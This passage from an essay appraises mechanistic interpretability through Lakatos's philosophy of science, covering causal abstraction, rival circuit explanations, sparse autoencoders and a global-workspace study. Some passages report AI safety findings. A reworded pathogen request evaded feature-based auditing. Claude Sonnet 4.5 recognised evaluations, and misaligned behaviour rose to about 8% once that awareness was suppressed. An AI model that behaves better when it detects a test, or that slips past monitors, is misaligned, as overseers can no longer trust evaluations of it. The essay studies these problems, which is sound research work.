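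This reply works for the controls themselves but less well for what researchers conclude when a control fails, because their instruments depend on the theory more than Maskelyne's clock did. A sparse autoencoder makes sense only if activations are sums of a few features. If it scores well on a random network, the scores, the autoencoder or the idea of features may be at fault, and the control cannot show which. Heap and colleagues blamed the scores, which could have been a way of protecting the autoencoders. But they had also expected latents from trained networks to be more complex, and their measure of spread supported this. They also used superposition, one of the programme's own ideas, to explain why random networks pass. In this case a control from outside the programme led to a modest theoretical advance.

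MIB's result for sparse autoencoders has not yet led to anything similar. Superposition gave researchers reason to expect latents to represent a model's variables better than single neurons do, but on this benchmark they did not. The autoencoders' training, the choice of tasks or the advantage that the scoring gives to DAS could explain the result. Researchers can test each explanation, because it implies that a particular change would let latents outperform neurons, but the benchmark does not indicate which to test first.

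## 2025–2026: Theories of when an explanation of a network is valid

A control can show that an explanation is no better than one found by chance, but it does not define a correct explanation. Some researchers have therefore started by stating what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, or what evidence a given claim needs, and derived tests from that. Such a definition may have consequences that nobody has checked yet, so it can in principle lead to the new predictions that Lakatos wanted.

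### Causal abstraction

The most developed definition comes from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*. On their account, an algorithm describes a network correctly if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The definition needs three things:

- an algorithm A, written as a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one
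- a map τ that converts the states of the network N into values of those variables
- agreement under interventions, so that for every permitted change i to the network and the matching change i′ to the algorithm, τ(N run with i) = A run with i′

Changing the network, running it and translating the result therefore gives the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm and running that.

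A small example, simplified from one by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, uses a task from the original DAS experiments, deciding whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if x₁ = x₂ and to 0 otherwise, does the same with B₂ for x₃ and x₄, and answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂. The network takes inputs of 0 or 1 and computes

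h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

y = |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|

It outputs "yes" if y = 0. The map sets B₁ to 1 when h₁ = h₂, which happens only when both are zero, and sets B₂ from h₃ and h₄ in the same way. In the table, the starting input is (1, 1, 1, 0), and the copied values come from a run on (0, 1, 0, 0), whose first two entries differ from each other.

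| What one copies | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer after the matching swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | No | No |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| h₁ only | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | No | Yes |

The second row supports the claim that h₁ and h₂ together stand for B₁, and the same agreement holds for every other pair of inputs. The third row refutes the claim that h₁ alone stands for B₁.

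Trained networks rarely keep their variables in such tidy groups of neurons, so the theory allows the network's state to be rewritten in new coordinates first, provided the rewriting is reversible. DAS looks for a suitable rotation. The theory also has a graded version for algorithms that match a network only approximately, and interchange intervention accuracy is one way to measure the match. Geiger and colleagues described activation patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders in the theory's terms, which makes each method's assumptions easier to see.

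This theory would have given someone in 2021 a reason to distrust neuron labels based on top examples, because reading examples involves no intervention. But the theory could not have predicted the subspace illusion. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, patching along the illusory direction always has the same effect on the output as patching the third unit, so both satisfy the definition perfectly and count as equally good places to find the variable.

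### When the map can be anything

The definition doesn't limit how complicated the rewriting may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
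- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use only values the network or algorithm can reach by running inputs and making earlier swaps of the same kind.

The pairs task shows roughly why this works. Suppose a network has memorised the right answer to every input. Each activation belongs to a single input, so a complicated enough map can translate an activation back into its input. The map can then change the input so that the first pair no longer matches, and translate the result into the activation the new input would have caused. The network then gives the answer the algorithm requires, since it answers every input correctly. The map has compared the pairs, and the network has only looked up an answer. The third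 assumption covers cases where no actual input has the required combination of values.

Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such maps. They compared maps that use single neurons, linear maps like those in DAS, and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. With linear maps, a small trained network matched the algorithm on the pairs task much less well in its third layer than in earlier ones. This difference, which had seemed to show where the network makes its comparisons, disappeared with non-linear maps, and accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

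They also tested Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object identification task. The algorithm for this task has one internal variable for the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map had near-perfect accuracy at every step, even before training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

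The theorem doesn't predict the results for untrained models, because those models violate its last assumption. These results suggest that a powerful map can learn the task itself and then push the network towards the right answer. The theorem does predict that perfect maps exist for networks that solve their task, and the experiments mostly found good ones. The exception was an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to their non-linear maps being too small.

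This is the clearest case in which a general theory led researchers to a new illusion. The DAS experiments on large random networks had hinted at the problem, but Sutter and colleagues derived it from the definition and then showed how easily it arises in practice.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which is justified only if networks represent information linearly. Causal abstraction does not imply that they do. Researchers who assume linearity may miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly, but without that assumption almost any algorithm may pass. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They found no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and noted that research on probes had not solved the same problem either. They were somewhat inclined to trust the linear maps, whose accuracy rose with the model's performance,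 but said they could not justify this formally.

The missing assumption is close to the programme's first claim, made by Olah and colleagues, that features correspond to directions. The theorem shows that if any reversible map is allowed, the claim that trained networks contain circuits is almost bound to be true and tells us little about them. The theorem about polyhedra has a similar problem if its defender defines a polyhedron as a solid that obeys it. The theorem about reversible maps doesn't refute the hard core, but it means that the claim about circuits has little content without some claim about features.

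This assumption can be tested. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks but know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But most of the searches used linear methods, which weakens this evidence. Banning non-linear maps also wouldn't prevent the subspace illusion, because a rotation, which is linear, is enough to produce it.

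### Judging the map by what it predicts

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar problem long before. They argued that if a physical system implements a program whenever its states can be matched to the program's, then ordinary objects implement programs that nobody would attribute to them. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues (2025) treat the new theorem as a stronger form of the old argument because it holds even with a causal requirement.

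They accept that the network implements the algorithm but deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. They illustrate the distinction with a circuit for the pairs task that computes D₁, which records whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer. The circuit has no separate variable for whether the second pair matches. But D₁ equals D₂ exactly when the second pair matches, so one can define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂" and map the original algorithm onto the circuit. Changing B₁ while leaving B₂ alone then requires changing D₁ and also replacing the rule that calculates D₂.

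Such a map gives a researcher control over the circuit on familiar inputs. Geiger and colleagues think that people usually want more from an explanation, above all a prediction of what the system will do in new situations. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by judging whether each pair is the same, the child should also solve it with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and others in which locating a model's variables with linear maps helped predict how it would handle altered versions of a task, for example when a price appeared in a different currency.

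This standard resembles Lakatos's, but it applies to a single explanation instead of a series of theories. Sutter and colleagues' results give it some support. A non-linear map they trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another set. But the maps had passed tests on new sentences containing names from training, so a researcher has to decide in advance how far an explanation should generalize.

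The standard would count against some of the earlier illusions, including neuron labels that change with the text collection and simplified models that fail on unfamiliar inputs. It would not clearly exclude the illusory direction in GPT-2 small, which kept its partial effect on new names and a new sentence template. Because the standard concerns which maps to trust, it changes the protective belt rather than the core. It also means researchers can choose between linear and non-linear maps by experiment, although they cannot test a map on every input that might matter.

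### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Several explanations can pass the same test for reasons other than too much freedom in the map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one passes the accepted criteria. They used networks small enough to list every candidate circuit.

Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In one approach, they found circuits that gave the right output on their own and then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions.

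| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own | 85 |
| Average number of consistent interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Algorithms they tried to locate in the network | 2, both successfully |
| Perfect matches between those algorithms and groups of neurons | 159 |

One neuron can have several interpretations because the analyst must choose which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. With a cutoff between 0 and 1, the neuron computes OR, and with a cutoff between 1 and 2, it computes AND. The rest of the circuit rules out some interpretations but often leaves many. Méloux and colleagues counted two interpretations as one if they differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

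As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, but found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone.

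These counts probably exaggerate the problem for circuits in language models. Circuits only had to reproduce the output, which is the faithfulness criterion. Wang and colleagues' completeness and minimality criteria would have rejected at least some of these circuits. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so an explanation has little behaviour to account for. The networks also had more neurons than they needed. Méloux and colleagues expected a network that performs several tasks to have less spare capacity and so fewer explanations for each task. When they trained networks on up to six logic gates, the number of explanations fell, though not significantly beyond four gates. A language model performs many more tasks but also has vastly more components, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

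The matches for algorithms are harder to dismiss because they passed every interchange intervention. They also show that non-uniqueness does not depend on complex non-linear maps.

The finding that several circuits can pass the same test makes some earlier results less surprising, such as a simpler circuit for indirect object identification having a better faithfulness score than the published one. But Wang and colleagues had already described how two identical sub-circuits could mislead a researcher, so the finding shows how common a known problem can be and does not predict a new kind of problem.

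### Whether rival explanations do any harm

Méloux and colleagues offered several answers. Researchers could demand more of an explanation, for instance that it account for every part of the network and give causal reasons for leaving a part out. Choosing the simplest explanation did not help in their experiments, because many were equally simple. The team also doubted that one extra neuron was a good reason to reject a quite different algorithm. Researchers could also combine several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do, or accept several explanations, as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it.

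The last answer has a precedent in physics. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form. The two forms use different basic quantities but give identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Researchers could likewise choose between two explanations of a network by convenience if both predict the same results for every intervention they care about.

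Whether this reply works depends on what the explanations disagree about. If either of two circuits is enough to produce a behaviour, explanations that each name a different one imply different results when a part is removed. The original test failed to distinguish them only because it did not include that experiment. In practice, a researcher who disables one circuit to stop a harmful behaviour will fail if another can produce it. The comparison with mechanics works better for explanations that still agree after such experiments.

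Non-uniqueness does not contradict the proposed hard core, because Olah and colleagues claimed that people can find and understand circuits, not that each behaviour has only one. It does undermine the belt's assumption that only one explanation would pass the accepted tests. But if large models turned out to have thousands of incompatible explanations that no feasible experiment could tell apart, it would become hard to say what it means to understand a circuit.

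### Matching each claim to its evidence

Another way to deal with this is to claim less. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures in interpretability come from evidence that answers a different question from the one researchers claim to have answered. They classify claims using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

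| Level | Question | What a positive result would support | What it would not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | One can predict refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
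| Counterfactual | Would this particular prompt have led to refusal if an activation had been different? | The change would have worked in this case | It would work for other prompts |

Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. If a label predicts when a latent is active, that is evidence of association, but it does not show that the model uses the latent for the concept in the label. Similarly, ablating a circuit provides evidence about an intervention without showing that the behaviour depends on that circuit alone.

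Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. They compare the problem to distinguishing two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if a text's topic and sentiment always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can show which of them a direction represents. Researchers have to find or create texts in which only one changes.

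This framework would have classified all three main illusions as claims that went beyond their evidence, but it would not have identified which were false, since an unsupported claim can still be true. Joshi and colleagues say they did not discover these problems and are trying to describe them in one language. The levels also fit networks imperfectly. Researchers can never observe what would have happened to a person under different circumstances, but they can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed. The rerun alone does not show what the changed activation meant, which is usually the harder question.

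By Lakatos's standards, the proposal is better than a list of forbidden methods because it gives reasons for its restrictions. But those reasons come from a general theory of causation and would apply equally to a network with no understandable features. The proposal affects what researchers may infer from their instruments but does not change the programme's core.

### Proving that a replacement network is faithful

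The other proposals concern the link between an explanation and the network, but many explanations describe a substitute for part of it. Researchers often replace part of a model with a network that is easier to interpret, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input. Ladner and Althoff (2026) call these interpretable replacement networks in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers usually check them on ordinary text, but a replacement that matches the original well on average there can still make large errors on slightly different inputs.

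Ladner and Althoff first tested whether the features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. They took the 20 most active features before and after the change, and measured the overlap as a fraction of all the features in either list. Two lists that share 16 features score 0.67, and two that share five score 0.14. The table gives averages across layers for five model families.

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, sentence rephrased | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, sentence rephrased |
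|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | Not reported | Not reported |

In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, a reworded request about growing a pathogen activated features for workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on the features would have let it through. The results vary widely. Ladner and Althoff emphasise reductions in overlap of 73% and 95%, but those figures come from the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, which did worse than any other replacement. Rewording can also change a sentence's meaning, and the model may respond to that change. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-synonym changes, so a faithful replacement should show some change too.

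To separate the replacement's errors from the model's own instability, Ladner and Althoff used formal verification, which proves a statement about every point in a region instead of testing samples from it. They built a region around the activations that a sentence and its variants produce, and looked for the smallest number δ for which they could prove that

|MLP(x) − transcoder(x)| ≤ δ

for every x in the region and every coordinate of the output. For an autoencoder, they compared x with its reconstruction. They also searched for inputs with large errors, so the true worst case must lie between the largest error they found and the bound they proved. Both were larger in later layers of GPT-2, which means that the growing error was not just due to a loose proof.

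This work quantifies a problem that Friedman and colleagues had found with simplified models, which can match the original on familiar inputs and differ on others. It would not have predicted misleading neuron labels or the subspace illusion, because people could misinterpret the parts of a replacement even if it reproduced a layer exactly. Accepting a small δ also doesn't require believing in features. The proofs cover one layer at a time, and the regions include mixtures of activations that no sentence would produce, so the bounds may overstate the difference on real text.

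Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to keep the worst-case error small. The proven bound fell by about 90%, and the autoencoder used far fewer features for each input. Yet they could prove survival under rewording for only two or three of the top 20 features, though more may survive. They thought the remaining instability probably came from GPT-2 itself. If so, a better interpretability tool would not remove it, and the proposed hard core would have to accommodate features that change when someone substitutes a synonym.

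## 2025–2026: Judgments on the programme, and objections to judging it this way

While some researchers were working out what makes an explanation valid, others were deciding whether explanations were still worth looking for. This second group reached different conclusions, and some gave the illusions more weight than others did.

### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well sparse autoencoders had done at detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Some of these prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop a model from refusing. The researchers expected a classifier that used only a few latents to do well on unfamiliar prompts. If latents match the concepts a model uses, such a classifier should pick out the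 concepts that make a request harmful. A linear probe, which uses the whole activation, might also learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources and with other jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the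 autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders had also lost relevant information. When a linear probe used an autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

The latents were more useful for finding faults in the data. One of them responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected such differences before the final comparison, and this helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal such faults.

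In Lakatos's terms, a novel prediction of the theory behind sparse autoencoders had failed. Smith and colleagues could not tell which assumption was at fault. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, the autoencoders might have learned those concepts badly or missed some, or the latents might represent accidental differences just as well as real ones. In hindsight, they also doubted that even a perfect autoencoder should have been expected to outperform the alternative.

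The result counts against an assumption in the protective belt, that autoencoders find the directions researchers need. The claim that features are directions is unaffected, because a linear probe is itself a direction, and it worked almost perfectly.

The team cut back its research on autoencoders partly because of this result. It also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and known faults such as feature absorption and low sensitivity. Its main argument was that if autoencoders were a great advance, it should be easier to name tasks on which they beat simple methods.

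### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind went further, explaining in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). It then looks for a "proxy task" and tries the simplest methods first. A proxy task is an objective test on today's models that stands in for the original problem.

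Its leading example came from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests before release, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations during the evaluation. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda said that the field's ambitious work had been basically useless here and that a single subtraction had been enough.

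This example may share a weakness with subspace patching. If the subtracted direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, the intervention would have produced the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind raised this possibility in a footnote but thought it unlikely. Success on a proxy task shows that an intervention does something, but researchers need other evidence about why it works.

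The team attributed the change partly to newer models, which behave in ways worth studying that earlier models did not. It also said that progress towards complete understanding had been disappointing, and that existing methods struggled with long chains of reasoning and with models that act over many steps. Its list of obstacles includes the persistent errors in autoencoders' reconstructions and self-repair, in which components take over from one another, which makes ablation results unclear. These anomalies therefore played a part, but the team thought its strongest argument was that the new approach seemed more useful. It did not list the subspace illusion among its reasons, although Nanda had the original idea for that illusion.

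It is less clear whether the team gave up the hard core. According to another footnote, the team thinks that networks have some legible structure, which drives their behaviour in important ways, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. It is willing to study the first and ignore the second. This is compatible with the core as stated in the first section, which is only that people can find and understand features and circuits, not that they can explain everything. But Smith and colleagues had already written that they did not know whether the "true concepts" that autoencoders were supposed to find exist, and little of the new work depends on whether they do.

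The positive heuristic changed more. Olah and colleagues had planned to work from small structures up to larger ones, while Nanda's team now chooses problems by their usefulness and is willing to use methods that don't involve looking inside a network. The team said this was no longer mechanistic interpretability. Its answer to whether it was just giving up was "Maybe?", and it agreed that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. The most natural reading is that the team left the research programme without claiming to have refuted its core.

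A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that if researchers must always beat methods that ignore a network's internals, work will be selected for winning that comparison rather than for producing understanding. The team's position leaves some room for understanding, because a proxy task can test a prediction that follows from an explanation. For example, if one direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. Lakatos would have approved of such predictions, but he also wanted them to come from a developing theory, which the pragmatic approach doesn't require.

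### In defence of complete understanding

A few days later Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI giving his own opinion, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compared understanding a network to using a debugger, which shows a program's internal state as it runs. Without one, a programmer has to guess at the fault from a few printed messages and can easily be misled. Gao also expected future AI to differ greatly from today's, and thought that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

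He argued that ambitious research does have a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values that an explanation predicts, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. He admitted that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He took this as a reason to value rigour more highly and work towards the harder tests.

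His evidence of progress was his group's work on sparse circuits, in which they train language models to have few connections. The circuit for indirect object identification contained 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and left the MLP layers unexplained. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao's group also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over the whole training distribution rather than over similar sentences.

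Gao's plan is closer to a Lakatosian positive heuristic than anything in Google DeepMind's account. He hoped to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to use the lessons from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. Newton, too, worked through models he knew were too simple. But the sparse circuits come from networks trained to be interpretable, so they don't yet show that ordinary networks contain such circuits. Gao acknowledged the difference and guessed that the methods would extend to existing models.

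One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even one reliable answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere would overturn it. The reader had once been more hopeful about weaker, approximate arguments, but self-repair and negative heads had made them look hard in practice. These anomalies from circuit research did change the reader's view of the ambitious aim. The reader also asked why anyone who had retreated to approximate arguments should still call the work ambitious, and Gao's post does not fully answer this. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another response to the debate, holds that both sides are right about something important but that each also misses something.

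### The case that the foundation is mistaken

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, rejected the hard core itself. They argued that large networks are complex systems whose behaviour arises from countless weak interactions and cannot be reduced to simple mechanisms. Similarly, meteorologists do not predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. A model's weights can take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp may have to fit in a paragraph. If such an explanation existed, they suggested, a much smaller model might have been enough. Shortening an explanation also tends to remove the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

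This argument is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one behaviour. A short account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names doesn't have to include what the model knows about cooking. The comparison with weather also allows for a middle level of explanation. Meteorologists explain storms through pressure, heat and moving air rather than molecules, and nobody has shown that networks lack a similar level. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, and Google DeepMind concedes much of it by distinguishing legible structure from messy heuristics.

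Of the judgments considered here, Hendrycks and Hiscott's makes the most direct use of an illusion. Their survey of failed methods includes the BERT result, along with unreliable saliency maps, a circuit in DeepMind's Chinchilla model that explained less once the task changed slightly, and Smith and colleagues' findings. They concluded that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". But they do not consider what researchers learned from these failures, such as why BERT's neurons seemed to change meaning. Some of the failures are also less general than they suggest, since only certain saliency methods ignored a network's weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott seem to have taken the illusions as confirming a doubt that rests mainly on the argument from complexity, and they wrote that Hendrycks had been pointing out limitations for years.

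They also recommended representation engineering as an alternative. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and strengthens or weakens them, without trying to trace circuits. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so he was comparing the programme with his own.

### Potts's answer to sceptics

Three months later, Christopher Potts of Stanford, who had co-written the reply to Makelov and colleagues, answered the argument from complexity in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He pointed out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. This is a good reason to expect experiments on networks to be easier, since one can repeat any run exactly and change any value, but it does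 not show that the resulting explanations will be short enough to use.

Potts answered the complaint that interpretability has not improved AI with several counterexamples. In 2013 researchers found a better image classifier by using an attribution method to analyse a classifier's decisions, and the discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design new kinds of language model. Potts counted any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. This broad definition makes it easier to argue that interpretability has improved AI, but it makes his argument weaker evidence for mechanistic work in particular.

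Potts found the objection about safety the hardest. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, circuit analysis played no part, and Potts wrote that he still couldn't point to a success story. He said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on behavioural tests in the near term while investing in interpretability for the long term. He wrote before the audit of Sonnet 4.5, which might have given him a partial example. His essay doesn't mention illusions, although he had disputed one. Like Nanda, he was responding to weak practical results, but he concluded that the field needed deeper theory as well as more practical successes.

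### A workspace inside a language model

Since these essays appeared, one large study, Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, has offered a better test of whether the programme can still predict something new. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced it in July 2026. The study takes its main idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, most processing in the brain is unconscious, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether a language model contains a small set of representations that play a similar role, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

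They looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Let h be the residual stream at some layer. A small change in h changes the final residual stream at the same and later positions, and a table of derivatives J describes how. Gurnee and colleagues averaged J over positions and a thousand prompts, so that it reflects a general tendency and not the use of a concept in one context. If w is the vector the model uses to score a certain word at the output, then

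v = Jᵀw

is the direction in h that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. The team calls the set of such directions the Jacobian lens. On most inputs only about 25 of them are strongly active, and combinations of this few directions make up what the team calls the J-space. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in a model's activations.

In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" component of the activations for "Rugby", the model answered rugby. They then took vectors for whole concepts, split each into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and repeated the swap with each part, keeping the changes equal in size. The part inside the J-space held only 6–7% of a typical concept's variation.

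| What the researchers swapped | Target reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |
| The rest, with the J-space held at its original values | No effect |

Much of this difference is expected, because the lens selects directions for their average effect on words. Removing a vector's strongest lens directions should therefore reduce its effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that some link to verbal report follows from the method.

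The subspace illusion is less of a worry for lens directions. If a direction d never affects the final residual stream, then Jd = 0, so a lens direction v satisfies v · d = w · (Jd) = 0. A lens direction therefore has no disconnected part of the kind that Makelov and colleagues described, at least on average. It could still be dormant, but its readings change with the prompt in ordinary runs, and a dormant direction's readings would not.

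The more surprising results concern abilities that the researchers did not use to define the lens. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while a model read a Spanish passage. The model then said that the language was French and that the French word for hello was "Bonjour", but it continued the passage in Spanish. The swap changed deliberate answers but not routine prediction, as one would expect from the theory.

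Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who had helped to develop the theory, added their own predictions in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The commentary discusses a draft of the study and marks which findings came later. Dehaene and Naccache noted that in people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and that the study had not shown this. Later analyses found that when the evidence was ambiguous, the early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-space quickly settled on one possibility. Dehaene and Naccache also suspected that the 25 active words included many duplicates, and Anthropic's team then found about six distinct ideas. They expected two simultaneous tasks to interfere with each other, but this was only partly confirmed, because performance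 fell moderately.

The study's clearest prediction was that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it on what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved in the same situations without any interruption. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. Ordinary training on ethical text might also improve behaviour, so the effect of removing these words is stronger evidence than the improvement.

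In the same collection of comments, Nanda reported that he had reproduced the central findings on the open-weights model Qwen 3.6 27B. He was convinced that models have some such space for intermediate results, but less sure of the details, and he expected the lens to produce many false alarms. He also warned that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the results are known.

This is progress by Lakatos's standards, because the account led to new predictions and experiments confirmed several of them. It also relies on the first claim in the proposed hard core, since the lens treats concepts as directions and the J-space as a few of them at a time. But the idea that models would have a workspace came from neuroscience and did not follow from the belief in features and circuits. Lakatos allowed that a programme can revive through a creative change in its positive heuristic.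 This may be an example, though one study is not enough to say so.

### Faulty instruments or false theories

Someone who accepts this history could still object to judging it with Lakatos's concepts. They could argue that an illusion discredits a method but not claims about networks, just as a faulty telescope isn't evidence against a theory of planets. Lakatos's Jodrell Bank example answers this objection, because testing a theory also tests the theory behind the instrument.

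The astronomers' optics did not depend on gravitation, but a sparse autoencoder assumes something about the network it is used to study. Smith and colleagues' failed prediction could therefore be due to either the autoencoders or the way the model represents harmful intent. The objection is right about some other failures, such as those in OpenAI's test of neuron labels, where a larger sample would have helped regardless of what the network was like.

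### Whether the field has one core

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe raised a different difficulty in *Mechanistic?* (2024), although they were not discussing Lakatos. They distinguished four uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest describes claims about causes inside a model, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural and refer to a particular community or to interpretability research as a whole. If the label covers people with such different aims, it is hard to see what they could all have agreed not to give up.

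The best answer is to appraise something narrower than the whole field, since Lakatos appraised series of theories rather than everyone who uses a certain word. One such series runs from the 2020 essay on features and circuits through superposition to sparse autoencoders and feature circuits, and its theories share something like the proposed core. Research on causal abstraction has separate origins and does not need that core, although it helped to expose one illusion and explain others. A verdict on the series therefore does not apply to the whole field, and neighbouring research may deserve part of the credit for a discovery.

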